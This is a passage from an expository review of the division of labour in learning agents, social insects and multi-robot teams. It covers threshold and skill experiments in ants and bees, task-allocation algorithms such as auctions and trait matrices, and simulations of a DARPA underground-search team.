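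Li concludes that competition causes the specialisation and that the bonus only speeds it up. The first claim is reasonable, since 0.33 is well above chance. But the bonus directly rewards learners for having a preference, and it accounts for most of the difference between 0.13 and 0.75. The score also describes each learner separately, so it would be high even if all eight preferred the same conditions. Li's proof that identical specialists cannot be stable also has a gap. If eight learners cover four equally valuable types of conditions in pairs, a learner that moves would split its reward three ways instead of two, so the pairs are stable.

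These learners compete with each other, unlike members of a team that shares one reward. Li also ran three standard MARL methods, which averaged 0.17 in four of the areas, only slightly above chance. That comparison is weak because Li did not tune the methods to the task, and because two of them have identical scores to three decimal places in all four areas.

### Readiness and skill

A threshold describes how readily an individual starts a task, not how fast or how well they do it. A tidy housemate may be the first to start washing the dishes but wash them slowly. A colony whose workers differ only in their thresholds is therefore still homogeneous in skill.

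Dornhaus (2008), in *Specialization Does Not Predict Individual Efficiency in an Ant*, marked 1,142 ants from 11 colonies and filmed them doing four jobs: carrying the young to a new nest, fetching honey solution, fetching dead flies and collecting sand grains. Dornhaus timed each ant's first two trips and compared the times with how strongly the ant concentrated on that job. Specialists were no faster at the first three jobs and slower at collecting sand grains. Ants that began a job sooner, which may indicate a low threshold for doing it, were not consistently faster either. If the timings are a good guide, the ants differed widely in skill and colonies could have exploited this, since the slowest trip with the young took more than 40 times as long as the fastest.

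Trip times may not be a good guide to skill in every job. An ant's time on its first trip predicted its time on the second only when it was carrying the young, and the samples for the other jobs were small. Specialists may also have been better in ways other than speed. Still, the sand collectors in these colonies were not the best at collecting sand, so it would have been wrong to infer their skill from the division of labour.

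Herman, Walton and Rueppell (2025), in *The Weak Worker Hypothesis*, propose that the animals that suffer most from a problem are the first to act on it. They blew hot air into two beehives and collected 42 bees that had started fanning their wings to cool the nest and 41 that had not. A day later they put all the bees in tubes, placed the tubes in water at 48 °C, and found that the fanners died sooner. The researchers call the result preliminary because it comes from two colonies, most of the bees were of unknown age, and fanning itself may have weakened them. They did not test how well the bees fanned.

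Readiness and skill could come to coincide in several ways. Practice may improve a worker's skill while lowering the worker's threshold for taking up the task, and the gains from practice described earlier then make the split worth keeping. Success may also encourage a worker to repeat a task. *Individual Experience Alone Can Generate Lasting Division of Labor in Ants* describes ants that were otherwise alike but took different jobs according to their past success at foraging. If skilled workers succeed more often, this feedback will steer them towards what they do well. In that experiment, however, the researchers controlled which ants found prey, so the ants' jobs did not reflect differences in skill.

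A third possibility is that natural selection produces fixed roles over generations. Vásárhelyi et al. (2015), in *Evolution of heritable behavioural differences*, modelled groups that do best when their members split evenly between two subtasks. Each individual inherits a tendency to choose one subtask and a level of efficiency at each, and being better at one makes it worse at the other. If this trade-off is strong enough, the population splits into two types, each of which usually chooses the subtask it does more efficiently. These individuals are born with different skills, as Plato supposed, but the skills evolved because their ancestors divided the work.

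Selection does not always favour specialisation. Duarte and colleagues modelled how workers' thresholds for taking up each of two tasks evolve in colonies that all start with the same thresholds. In their standard version, both thresholds fell to zero within 4,000 generations, so every worker was always willing to do either task and specialisation disappeared. When colonies gained mainly by getting more work done, workers evolved different thresholds only if switching tasks carried a penalty.

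### Mixed colonies of clonal ants

Few experiments vary the members of a group as cleanly as those in *Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor* (Ulrich, Kawakatsu and colleagues, 2021), which used the clonal raider ant. This species has no queen, and its workers all lay eggs at the same time, without mating, so researchers can assemble colonies of ants that are the same age and almost genetically identical. Even these ants divide their work. In an earlier study, *The emergence of division of labor among clonal ants*, they did so in colonies of only six, and individual ants specialised more as colonies grew.

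Ulrich and colleagues built 120 ant colonies of 8 or 16 workers, each with one larva per worker. Some colonies had one type of worker and others had an even mix of two. The types differed in their genes (genotype A or B), their age (one month or three) or their build (regular workers, or larger "intercastes" with more egg-producing tissue). Webcams photographed each colony about every 400 seconds, and software tracked each ant by its paint marks. The researchers measured how widely each ant ranged around its average position, because ants that nurse the larvae stay close to the nest and foragers range further.

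The first simulation modelled colonies whose types differed only in their average threshold. It predicted that pure colonies of either type would behave the same on average, because the same demand calls for the same amount of work. In mixed colonies, the type with the lower threshold should do more of the task, so these colonies should have more division of labour than pure ones.

The ants matched these predictions only in part.

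| Types | In separate colonies | In mixed colonies |
|---|---|---|
| Genotypes A and B | B ranged further | B still ranged further, but the gap was smaller |
| Old and young | Old ants ranged further | The gap did not change detectably |
| Regular workers and intercastes | No significant difference | Regular workers ranged further |

Only the experiments that mixed builds matched the simulation's prediction. Groups of different genotypes or ages already behaved differently when they lived apart, which thresholds alone cannot explain. Mixed colonies had more division of labour than unmixed ones in the age and build experiments, but half of the comparisons in the genotype experiments showed no significant difference.

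The researchers then let the types also differ in efficiency, the amount an ant reduces demand while it works. In one simulation, ants of one type reduce demand by 4.5 units a step and ants of the other by 2, while demand grows by 0.6 units per ant. A pure colony of the efficient type needs 13% of its ants on the task at any time, and a pure colony of the other type needs 30%. In an even mix where both types respond equally readily, 18% of each type must work. The efficient ants therefore work more than they would in a pure colony, and the inefficient ones work less. As with the genotypes, the two types behave more alike in a mixed colony than in separate ones.

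In the expanded model, unequal efficiency makes the types more alike in a mixed colony, while unequal thresholds make them less alike. To match the results for mixed genotypes, the effect of efficiency has to be stronger. The effect of thresholds has to be stronger to match the results for mixed builds, and the two effects have to cancel to match those for mixed ages. Demand from the larvae also matters. With genotype A larvae, the A workers changed their behaviour more than the B workers did, but there was no such imbalance with B larvae.

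The expanded model reproduces every pattern, but nobody had measured the ants' thresholds or efficiencies, and the researchers chose values that fit. They describe the mechanisms as candidates. The evidence against thresholds as the sole explanation is stronger, because it comes from the behaviour of real colonies.

Comparative advantage predicts that members with different skill ratios should take different jobs. The ants in this model respond only to demand, without comparing what each would give up by doing one job instead of another. A difference in skill therefore leads to a difference in workload, which can shrink in a mixed group.

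### What final roles say about starting differences

The finished division of labour is a poor guide to how the members differed at the start. The five simulated workers of Theraulaz and colleagues started out identical and became specialists, and the regular workers and intercastes behaved alike until they shared a nest. But anyone who compared the two genotypes only in mixed colonies would underestimate how differently they behave apart.

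The size of the final gap between workers is a particularly poor guide to how different they were at the start. When doing a task makes a worker readier to do it again, workers' thresholds for taking it on move towards the limits of 1 and 1,000 whether they began far apart or almost equal. Practice can likewise turn a small difference in skill into a large one. A test after a year of specialised work measures only a cook's current skill. To find out how much of that skill the cook had at the start, a researcher would have to test on the first day or make a comparison with cooks who never divided the work.

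Who ends up in which role is more informative, at least over repeated runs like those described earlier. But a member can get the same job every time without differing from the others in skill. The nurses in the experiment by Tanaka and colleagues went back to nursing after a week outside, so they differed from the foragers in some lasting way. But the most likely explanation is that they were young and could still lay eggs.

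## Assigning tasks to robots with known capabilities

Engineers with a mixed team of robots can often learn from specification sheets and tests what each robot can carry, sense and reach, whereas biologists usually have to infer an ant's skills from its behaviour. The engineers use those figures to decide which robot does what, a problem roboticists call multi-robot task allocation. For two cooks making one dish, a few lines of arithmetic are enough to divide the work by comparative advantage. With dozens of robots, and tasks that no robot can do alone, even a computer may not find the best division of work in a reasonable time.

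### Easy and hard allocation problems

Gerkey and Matarić (2004), in *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems*, classified allocation problems by the answers to three questions:

- Can each robot do only one task at a time, or can some do several?
- Does each task need exactly one robot, or do some tasks need several?
- Does the team assign tasks only for the present moment, or does it know enough to plan ahead?

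The answers divide these problems into eight kinds. Most mobile robots can do little except move around, so they rarely do two tasks at once. Most research therefore concerns the four kinds in the table.

| Robots per task | Assignment | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Now | Each robot follows one of several moving targets | Quick to solve exactly |
| One | Over time | There are more jobs than robots, so each robot needs a list of jobs | NP-hard |
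| Several | Now | The team splits into groups, one for each task | NP-hard |
| Several | Over time | Packages of different sizes leave one depot, and the larger ones need more carriers | NP-hard |

A fast method for any NP-hard problem could also be used to quickly solve many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Small cases may still be easy, but the time needed for an exact answer tends to become impractical as the cases get bigger.

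Gerkey and Matarić also assume that tasks are independent, so no task has to wait for another to finish. *A comprehensive taxonomy for multi-robot task allocation* points out that their scheme therefore does not cover problems where the value of one assignment depends on the others. For example, the extra distance a delivery robot travels to reach one address depends on which other addresses are on its round.

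### The ordinary assignment problem

The quick case has been familiar to economists for decades as the problem of matching workers to jobs. Each robot estimates its utility for each task, which is the expected quality of its work minus the expected cost. The utility is zero if the robot can't do the task or if the cost is higher than the quality. If $U_{ij}$ is robot $i$'s utility for task $j$ and $w_j$ is the task's priority, the aim is to maximise

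$$\sum_i\sum_j x_{ij}\,U_{ij}\,w_j,$$

where $x_{ij}$ is 1 if robot $i$ gets task $j$ and 0 otherwise, and each robot gets one task. The Hungarian method, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1955, always finds the best answer. With $m$ robots and $n$ tasks, its running time grows in proportion to $mn^2$. Gerkey and Matarić solved cases with 300 robots and 300 tasks in under a second on a 700 MHz processor, which was already modest in 2004.

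Giving each task to whichever robot is best at it doesn't always work. Suppose two robots have to inspect two sites, and each inspection is worth 20. Robot A spends 10 units of energy on the near site and 11 on the far one. Robot B spends 11 on the near site and 20 on the far one.

| | Near site | Far site |
|---|---|---|
| Robot A's utility | 10 | 9 |
| Robot B's utility | 9 | 0 |

A greedy rule makes the most valuable match first, so it sends A to the near site and B to the far one, for a total utility of 10. Swapping them gives 18. A is better at both sites, but its utility is only 1 lower at the far site than at the near one, while B's is 9 lower. This is comparative advantage, as with the cooks, but because each robot does only one task, the comparison uses differences in utility instead of ratios of speeds.

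The greedy rule always achieves at least half of the best possible total, and this example comes close to that limit. Several robot systems of the time used it, and Gerkey and Matarić mention anecdotal evidence that it works extremely well on typical problems. When tasks arrive one at a time and robots can't change jobs, the rule gives each new task to the fittest free robot. This guarantees only a third of what a planner who knew all the tasks in advance could achieve, and no other rule can guarantee more.

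### Auctions

A team can also use an auction to find the best assignment without sending every robot's figures to one computer. Each task has a price, and each robot bids for the task that gives it the largest profit, which is its utility for the task minus the price.

The prices of the two inspection sites start at zero. A gains 10 from the near site and 9 from the far one, while B gains 9 from the near site and nothing from the far one. Both therefore bid for the near site, and its price rises. Once the price passes 1, A gains more from the far site and stops bidding. B gets the near site at a price just above 1, and neither robot can gain by changing its choice. Each robot compares only its own gains, and the team reaches the total of 18.

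In general, when the prices lead each robot to choose a different task, the allocation is the best possible. The auction takes longer if the highest utility is larger or if bids rise in smaller steps. It needs far fewer messages than a central computer, which has to receive every robot's utility for every task. Gerkey and Matarić still thought a central computer was probably better for teams of fewer than about 200 robots.

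The figures in an auction don't have to reflect differences in skill. In robot football, many of the players are interchangeable. Each one calculates its utility for every role from the current state of the game, and the team reassigns the roles about ten times a second. Identical robots take different roles because they are in different places, like the cooks who run the same policy from different parts of the kitchen. One team found that its players swapped roles too often, so its program allowed a swap only if both players gained.

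Auctions work less well for jobs that need several robots, because a robot that can't do a job alone has no obvious way to decide what to bid. Neville, Messing and colleagues (2021) note in *An Interleaved Approach to Trait-Based Task Allocation and Scheduling* that auction methods for such jobs need a person to split the job into pieces that one robot can do, or to specify how many robots of each type it needs.

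### Why coalitions are hard

A coalition is a group of robots assigned together to one task. A coalition's value generally differs from the sum of what its members could achieve separately. If a task needs a gripper, a group without one is worth nothing, however capable its members are otherwise. The planner therefore needs a value for every possible group, and twenty robots can form more than a million groups.

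The planner then has to divide the team into non-overlapping groups with the highest total value. This is the set partitioning problem, which is NP-hard. Airlines face a version of it when they assign crews to flights, and by the mid-1990s they had approximate methods that handled hundreds of rows and columns in at most tens of seconds. Planners can also rule out many groups in advance, such as those whose members are more than 50 metres apart.

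### Trait matrices

Listing the value of every group of robots takes a lot of work, and the list is useless as soon as the team changes. Trait-based methods instead describe robots and tasks separately. A trait is a measurable part of a robot's capability, such as its payload or sensor range.

Suppose a team has three robots. The first can lift 10 kg and has no camera, the second can lift 4 kg and has one camera, and the third can't lift anything but has one camera. One task is to lift a 12 kg crate, and the other needs a camera. The robot trait matrix $Q$ has a row for each robot, and the requirement matrix $Y^*$ has a row for each task. In both, the first column is for kilograms and the second for cameras:

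$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\4&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Y^*=\begin{pmatrix}12&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

An allocation $A$ is a table of ones and zeros with a row for each task and a column for each robot. Multiplying $A$ by $Q$ adds up the traits of the robots on each task. If the first two robots lift the crate and the third films, then

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad AQ=\begin{pmatrix}14&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

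Every entry of $AQ$ is at least as large as the matching entry of $Y^*$, so the allocation is sufficient. Of the 27 ways to give each robot one task or none, only this one works. Without the second robot, the first is 2 kg short of the required lift. The third robot adds nothing to the lift, so it has to provide the camera.

The second robot is as good at filming as the third, but it lifts because the third can't. Its role therefore depends on its teammates' skills as well as its own. If the first robot could lift 12 kg, the second could film or stay idle.

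Neville and colleagues built a planning program called ITAGS on this method. It starts with an empty allocation and adds one robot to one task at a time. At each step it gives priority to allocations that finish early and have a small shortfall, which is the unmet requirements divided by the total requirements. The shortfall measure adds kilograms to cameras. In the example, being 2 kg short counts as 2/13 (15%) and missing the camera as 1/13 (8%), although either one leaves a task undone. Mixing the units affects only the order of the search, because the program doesn't accept a plan until the shortfall is zero.

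The researchers compared ITAGS with a version that matched traits first and made a schedule afterwards, using 105 simulated emergencies in which 6 to 12 robots rescued survivors, put out fires and repaired buildings. The second version's plans took 168% longer to carry out on average. It tended to give most of the tasks to the robots with the highest trait values, so fewer tasks could run at the same time. Assigning tasks by capability alone can therefore make the most capable robots a bottleneck.

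In another test, Neville and colleagues compared ITAGS with two earlier programs on 50 problems with 20 robots and 40 tasks each. ITAGS allocated every task, while the other two allocated 32.4% and 56.4% on average. The better of those two assumes that every extra robot speeds a task up. This is false for a task with a minimum requirement, because a robot that can lift only 5 kg can't move a 10 kg object at all by itself. The comparison favours ITAGS, since the other two were designed for problems with deadlines, where some tasks can go undone, and these problems had no deadlines.

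### Scheduling coalitions

When tasks outnumber robots, coalitions have to form, finish a task and break up, and a task can't start until the last member arrives. Aswale and Pinciroli (2023), in *Heterogeneous Coalition Formation and Scheduling with Multi-Skilled Robots*, compared an exact method with a quick one for forming and scheduling these coalitions. In their model, a robot either has a skill or lacks it, each task needs a set of skills, and the aim is for the last robot to finish as early as possible.

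The exact method writes every rule of the problem as an equation or inequality and passes them to a commercial solver. The quick method is greedy: it picks the robot and task for which the robot would supply the most missing skills, and breaks ties in favour of the robot that can arrive first. It fills the rest of that task's coalition in the same way, then moves on to the next task. Choosing robots that each bring several skills keeps coalitions small, so fewer robots wait for others to arrive.

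Aswale and Pinciroli tested both methods on teams of 4 robots with 8 tasks, using 30 random layouts for each number of skills. The greedy schedules typically took 1.15 times as long as the best possible ones with two skills, and 1.36 times as long with eight. The greedy method was thousands of times faster in the two-skill cases, and the exact solver needed up to 5,000 seconds for one eight-skill case. The solver usually found its first workable schedule quickly, and spent part of its time proving that no better one existed.

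The greedy method also planned 1,024 tasks for 32 robots with 64 skills in 45 to 50 seconds. The exact solver had not found any valid schedule for problems of this scale after three hours, so nobody knows how good the greedy schedules were. The gap between the two methods had widened as the number of skills rose from two to eight, and it could well be larger with 64.

No robot could have more than half of the skills. In the two-skill cases, each robot therefore had exactly one, so any task that needed both required a coalition. These teams had to divide the work because of their hardware, like the cooks who can each do only one subtask.

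Some recent schedulers use neural networks for the same problem. *SADCHER* (2025) schedules changing coalitions of different robots in real time using attention, the neural network component on which language models are built. *Learning Altruistic Collaboration in Heterogeneous Multi-Team Systems* (2026) covers several teams, combining a learned allocation method with transfers of robots between teams based on how much each transfer helps one team and hurts the other.

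### The specialisation matrix

A robot doesn't always have to commit to a single task. Notomista, Mayya and colleagues (2019), in *An Optimal Task Allocation Strategy for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, let each robot work on all the tasks at once with different priorities, and they recalculate the priorities continuously while the robots move. Each robot $i$ has a specialisation matrix

$$S_i=\mathrm{diag}(s_{i1},\ldots,s_{iM}),$$

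a table that is zero everywhere except on its diagonal, where $s_{im}$ is the robot's suitability for task $m$. Despite its name, the matrix describes skill and not behaviour.

At each moment, a program chooses the robots' movements and priorities to make the following sum as small as possible:

$$C\,\lVert\pi^*-\pi_h\rVert^2+\sum_{i}\Big(\lVert u_i\rVert^2+\sum_m s_{im}\,\delta_{im}^2\Big).$$

The first term measures the difference between the share of robots that the engineer wants on each task, $\pi^*$, and the share actually on it, $\pi_h$, weighted by $C$. The term $\lVert u_i\rVert^2$ represents the energy robot $i$ spends moving. The last term penalises neglect, where $\delta_{im}$ is how far robot $i$ falls short on task $m$. The program multiplies this shortfall by the robot's suitability for the task, so a robot that is good at a task adds more to the sum by neglecting it.

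The program also has to avoid counting robots on tasks they can't do, so it uses a projector, $P_i=S_iS_i^{\dagger}$, where $S_i^{\dagger}$ is $S_i$ with each non-zero suitability replaced by its reciprocal. If a robot's suitabilities for three tasks are 2, 0 and 0.5, the diagonal of the projector is $2\times\tfrac12=1$, then 0, then $0.5\times2=1$. Multiplying the robot's priorities by the projector removes the second task and leaves the others unchanged. If the program gave that robot top priority on the second task, $\pi_h$ would not change and the team would still be short of a robot there, so the program has to find another one. The projector depends only on whether a robot can do a task, and how well the robot can do it affects only the penalty for neglect.

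Notomista and colleagues assigned tasks to ten real robots in the Robotarium, a laboratory that researchers can use remotely. The team had to spread out to watch an area and also form a circle, with half the robots on each task. Four robots were suited only to watching, four only to forming the circle, and two had a suitability of 0.5 for each task. The first eight took the tasks they were suited to, and the other two split between the tasks.

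All ten robots moved in the same way, and the researchers assigned the suitabilities as numbers. The team split because its target was half and half, and ten identical robots with the same target would have split too. The matrices determined the jobs of eight robots and left the other two robots' jobs open.

### Recomputing roles after a part fails

The 2019 method requires someone to supply the suitabilities. In *A Resilient and Energy-Aware Task Allocation Framework for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, Notomista, Mayya and colleagues (2021) calculate them from each robot's hardware through two intermediate steps.

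1. A table lists each robot's features, meaning parts such as wheels, propellers or a camera.
2. A second set of tables lists the bundles of features that provide each capability. Wheels alone provide movement, and so do propellers alone. Streaming live video needs both a camera and a radio. A robot has a capability if it has every part in at least one of the bundles.
3. A third table lists the capabilities that each task needs, and how many robots must have each one.

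The suitability $s_{ij}$ is 1 if robot $i$ has at least one capability that task $j$ needs, and 0 otherwise. One capability is enough because the members of a coalition can combine theirs. A separate condition requires that enough of the robots on each task have each capability the task needs. An extension gives some bundles more weight than others because, for example, tracks cope better than wheels with rough ground.

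If a part breaks, the program deletes it from the robot's list of features and recalculates everything derived from that list. In one example, two robots each have wheels, a camera and a radio. The first has to visit a place, and the second has to visit a different place and stream video from it. The second robot then loses its radio, so it can no longer stream. Its suitability for the video task is still 1, because the task also needs movement and the robot can still drive. But the task needs one robot that can stream, and only the first robot can, so the two swap tasks.

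An 80-second experiment in the Robotarium tested this on a team of five robots. One robot had to drive to a goal while three others escorted it in a ring and kept their cameras on a fixed point. All five robots had cameras. Four had wheels, and the fifth could fly. The cameras were simulated, and so was the flying robot, using a ground robot with the image of a drone projected at its position.

After 15 seconds, the researchers disabled the camera of one of the escorts. The program reassigned that robot to drive to the goal, which needed no camera, and the robot that had been driving there joined the escort. At about 50 seconds, the new escort got stuck on a slippery patch that the program had no information about. Since no part had failed, the program had no feature to delete from its list, so it lowered the robot's suitability because the robot was making less progress than expected. This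 is a simple form of estimating an unknown capability. When the suitability reached zero, the flying robot took over the escort job, and the team completed both tasks.

This resembles the test of swapping agents' skills to see whether they trade jobs. The robots' skills changed mid-task and their roles changed with them, so here unequal skill clearly determined who did what. But the researchers programmed the robots to behave this way, so the experiment doesn't show whether robots that learn for themselves would do the same. The recovery also needed spare capability. A robot with a working camera was doing a job that didn't require one, and the flying robot had no task until the team needed it.

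This flexibility takes more computing time, because priorities that can only be 0 or 1 make the problem much harder to solve. The full program is usually too slow for large teams, so Notomista and colleagues have a central computer work out the roles more slowly while each robot quickly calculates its own movements. Between updates, the robots may be acting on outdated roles.

### When the figures are wrong

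All of these methods depend on measured or estimated figures, and Gerkey and Matarić warn that sensor noise and changes in the surroundings always make these figures inexact. By an optimal allocation, they mean the best one given the available information, including its errors.

How much an error matters depends on the kind of problem. At the two inspection sites, the best assignment beats the alternative by 8, so errors in the four utilities would have to add up to more than 8 before the robots went to the wrong sites. Errors matter much more when a task has a minimum requirement. Suppose a worn motor means that the robot listed at 4 kg can lift only 1 kg. The program still sends it to help with the 12 kg crate, but the two robots can lift only 11 kg together. If the robot is instead listed at 1 kg but can lift 4 kg, the program finds no solution, although one exists.

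Planners can allow for errors by treating each trait as a range of likely values. In *Desperate Times Call for Desperate Measures*, Rudolph, Chernova and Ravichandar (2021) studied teams in which robots of the same type vary in ability. They argue that a plan should not be based on either the average or the worst case if a task has a minimum requirement. Suppose a task needs 11 units and two coalitions both provide 10 on average. The first, with a standard deviation of 1, reaches 11 about 16% of the time, while the second, with a standard deviation of 3, does so about 37% of the time. A cautious planner would choose the first coalition, even though it is less likely to succeed. When the average is above the requirement, less variation is better.

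Rudolph and colleagues also simulated a team with a fire to put out and debris to clear. One task needed 11 units of one trait, and the other needed 14 units of a second trait. Six robots averaged 2 units of the first trait and 1 of the second, and nine robots averaged 1 unit of the first and 2 of the second. The researchers compared three plans that each used all fifteen robots.

| Plan | First task (needs 11) | Second task (needs 14) |
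|---|---|---|
| Based on averages | 13 | 13 |
| Based on avoiding variation | 11 | 14 |
| Based on the chance of success | 13 | 16 |

The figures are the average totals that each coalition provides. If the robots vary independently, the first two plans each complete both tasks about 25% of the time, and the third does so about 71% of the time. In the researchers' 10,000 simulated runs, the first two plans also had similar success rates, and the third did much better.

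The third plan's averages are above both requirements, so it didn't succeed by taking risks. It assigned fourteen of the fifteen robots to the task that used their stronger trait, which left a surplus to cover bad luck. The other two plans assigned more robots to the task that used their weaker trait. Dividing work by skill can therefore protect a team against errors in its skill estimates, as long as those estimates are right about which robots are better at which task.

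Sometimes every figure is accurate but a single number is the wrong way to describe the skill. Park, Ravichandar and Hutchinson (2026), in *Modeling and Optimizing the Provisioning of Exhaustible Capabilities for Simultaneous Task Allocation*, list several cases that trait matrices get wrong:

- **Traits that run out.** A robot with 100 litres of water can put out either of two fires that need 60 litres each, but not both. A matrix that checks each task separately assigns it to both.
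- **Traits that take time to deliver.** A robot may carry enough water but pump it too slowly.
- **Traits that don't add up.** Two robots that can each pull 50 kg may pull 100 kg together, but two robots that can each see 5 metres still can't see 10.
- **Battery charge.** Working faster drains a battery disproportionately quickly, so a robot may not have enough energy to do everything its other traits allow.

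Their planner, TRAITS, models all four. They compared it with ITAGS and another trait-based planner, CTAS, on 300 simulated warehouse problems. All of the TRAITS plans were workable, compared with 63.6% of the CTAS plans and 51.7% of the ITAGS plans. About 27% of the robots in the ITAGS plans had tasks for which they lacked sufficient traits. TRAITS was expected to get a perfect score because it rejects any plan that breaks the rules the researchers used for judging, most of which the older planners don't account for. The percentages still show how often the missing details matter in problems that always include consumable supplies and delivery rates. TRAITS took an average of 201 seconds to make a plan, compared with 31 for ITAGS. TRAITS still assumes that robots deliver supplies at a constant rate and never get in each other's way.

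A task's stated requirements can be wrong, as can the robots' stated skills. Srikanthan and Ravichandar (2021), in *Resource-Aware Adaptation of Heterogeneous Strategies for Coalition Formation*, point out that experts are often good at choosing a team for a job but bad at stating exactly what the job requires. Their method infers the requirements from coalitions that experts have chosen, by adding up the traits of the robots in each coalition.

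A coalition of robots can search an area well in more than one way, such as slowly with long-range sensors or quickly with short-range ones. Suppose experts sometimes choose coalitions with a speed of 1 and a range of 4, and sometimes ones with a speed of 4 and a range of 1. Averaging these gives a requirement of 2.5 for both, which neither kind of coalition meets. Srikanthan and Ravichandar therefore group similar coalitions and average within each group to get separate requirements for each strategy. Their program then chooses strategies and coalitions together for each new team, so it assigns the slow search to a team of slow robots with long-range sensors. In simulations that included *StarCraft II* battles and an emergency response, this method met the requirements and completed tasks more often than the alternatives they tried.

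## What mixed robot teams gained in an underground search

Most of the planners described so far start from a complete list of tasks. A rescue team outside a collapsed mine has no such list, because nobody knows how many passages there are or what blocks them. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran a competition on this problem, the Subterranean Challenge, from 2018 to 2021. According to DARPA, robots in the main scenario had to quickly give a small team of operators a picture of an unknown underground site before people went in.

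Eight teams reached the final, held in September 2021 in a cavern in Kentucky. The course combined tunnels, urban structures and caves. The robots looked for objects such as backpacks, phones and heated mannequins that stood in for survivors. A team scored a point for each object it identified and located to within five metres. Only one person per team could communicate with the robots once they were inside, and radio contact was poor.

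One finalist was CoSTAR, a team led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, whose robots had wheels, legs or rotors. Some of its members later published a mathematical model of the search in *Capability-Aware Task Allocation and Team Formation Analysis for Cooperative Exploration* (Ginting, Otsu and colleagues, 2022). They used the model to work out which robot should go where and which robots a team should bring.

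### Sectors, hazards and tree search

Ginting and colleagues divide the site into sectors. A hazard, such as a staircase, may lie between two neighbouring sectors, and each type of robot has its own chance of getting past it. In their notation,

$$p(t_{i,j}\mid \tau_k,\xi)$$

is the probability that a robot with capability $\xi$ gets from sector $i$ to sector $j$ when hazard $\tau_k$ lies between them. A robot that fails to cross breaks down and does nothing more for the rest of the mission.

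At the start the map is blank. When a robot enters a sector, it discovers the neighbouring sectors and the hazards on the way to them. It may also find an object, but the team gets the point only when the robot reports the object from within radio range. If a robot breaks down deep in the course, the team can therefore lose what that robot discovered.

At each step, a robot can head for new ground by itself, go where the human supervisor sends it, search its current sector more closely, or stay put, mostly to relay radio messages. The supervisor is a bottleneck because they can direct only one robot at a time.

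Even with a complete map, finding the best list of jobs for each robot is NP-hard, so the program uses Monte Carlo tree search. It simulates many ways the mission could continue from the current situation. The possible moves and their outcomes form a tree, and the program runs more simulations on branches that have gone well so far. It looks a limited number of steps ahead, carries out the best move it has found, updates the map and searches again.

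### Two robots and a staircase

The researchers first tried the model on a building with seven sectors on two floors, based on a power plant from an earlier round of the competition. One wheeled and one legged robot start on the upper floor, and together they can score at most four points. The legged robot will probably manage the stairs, but the wheeled one probably won't.

The best plan sends the legged robot downstairs and keeps the wheeled one upstairs. If the wheeled robot breaks down, the legged one comes back up and searches the rest of that floor. The program derived these roles from the robots' chances of crossing each hazard, without the researchers specifying them.

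Suppose each floor holds two objects, both robots search equally well, and the legged robot gets down the stairs safely nine times out of ten and the wheeled one two times out of ten. If the legged robot goes down and the wheeled one stays upstairs, the team finds an average of $2+0.9\times2=3.8$ objects. If they swap places, the average is $2+0.2\times2=2.4$. The wheeled robot is no better than the legged one at anything, but it has a comparative advantage upstairs because it is just as good there.

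Ginting and colleagues compared their plan with three others, using the same two robots. The figures are averages over 1,000 simulated missions.

| Policy | Points (maximum 4) | Robots lost (of 2) | Mission time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed plan | 3.58 | 0.59 | 8.15 |
| Supervisor directs every move | 3.58 | 0.59 | 16.57 |
| No supervision | 2.46 | 1.68 | 24.23 |
| Random actions | 1.04 | 1.97 | 33.71 |

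The gap between 3.58 and 2.46 combines the benefit of dividing the work by skill with the benefit of the supervisor's guidance, which the unsupervised robots lacked. That guidance helps most near hazards that can destroy a robot, such as stairs for the wheeled robot. To separate the two benefits, the researchers would have to keep the supervisor and make the two robots share both floors.

### Mixed and uniform teams

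The researchers also changed the team and kept the building the same.

| Team | Points | Robots lost |
|---|---|---|
| Two legged | 3.61 | 0.60 |
| One legged, one wheeled | 3.58 | 0.59 |
| One legged | 2.57 | 0.59 |
| Two wheeled | 2.56 | 1.53 |
| One wheeled | 2.07 | 0.86 |

A wheeled robot working alone scores 2.07 points, compared with 2.57 for a legged robot. But adding a wheeled robot to a legged one raises the score by 1.01 points, almost as much as adding a second legged robot (1.04). Adding a wheeled robot to another wheeled robot raises it by only 0.49. Specialisation therefore makes good use of a weaker robot. The mixed team also loses no more robots than a legged robot working alone, which suggests that the wheeled robot hardly ever tries the stairs.

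The mixed team scores 0.03 less than a pair of legged robots, a gap small enough to be chance. The legged pair loses hardly more machines than a single legged robot does, so probably only one of the two uses the stairs. If so, two identical robots split the building much as two different ones do, and unequal skill determines only which robot goes downstairs.

Ginting and colleagues argue that a team of robots with different bodies is more robust to different hazards. They cannot show this with their building, because its one important hazard favours legs and nothing in it favours wheels. In the model, every type of robot also has the same list of actions, with different chances of success. But in real searches, wheeled and tracked robots can carry heavy loads and have big batteries, according to Discover's *Deep underground robotic teamwork saves the day*.

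A mixed team has the clearest advantage when no single type of robot can cross every hazard. CoSTAR used legged robots for stairs and drones for vertical shafts. A team with only one of these types would miss whatever lay beyond the other obstacle.

Mixing robot types can also help when the team doesn't know what is ahead. Suppose the only way forward contains either stairs or deep mud, with equal probability. A legged robot gets past stairs 90% of the time and past mud 10% of the time, and a tracked robot does the reverse. If the team sends two legged robots, at least one gets through 99% of the time on stairs but only 19% of the time in mud, for an average of 59%. One robot of each type gives 91% either way. A team that knew it would meet stairs would do better with two legged robots. Ginting and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which a team built for known terrain can do better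 there but copes less well with other terrain.

Cost is another reason to mix robots. If a legged robot cost twice as much as a wheeled one, the mixed team in the table would cost a quarter less than two legged robots and earn 99% of their points. Hudson, Talbot and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing*, note that a mixed team can reserve its expensive robots for the tasks that only they can do.

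### Simulating the final

For the final, Ginting and colleagues modelled the real 121-sector course from DARPA's description. They list CoSTAR's team as four robots with legs, two with wheels and a drone. On average, the simulated team explored 73% of the sectors and found 14 objects.

The program sent legged robots to the bumpy caves and to the urban section, which had stairs and narrow passages, and sent wheeled robots to the tunnels. It held some robots back because the supervisor could not attend to them all. Robots in easy sectors went deep before returning to radio range, while those in difficult sectors reported more often in case they broke down.

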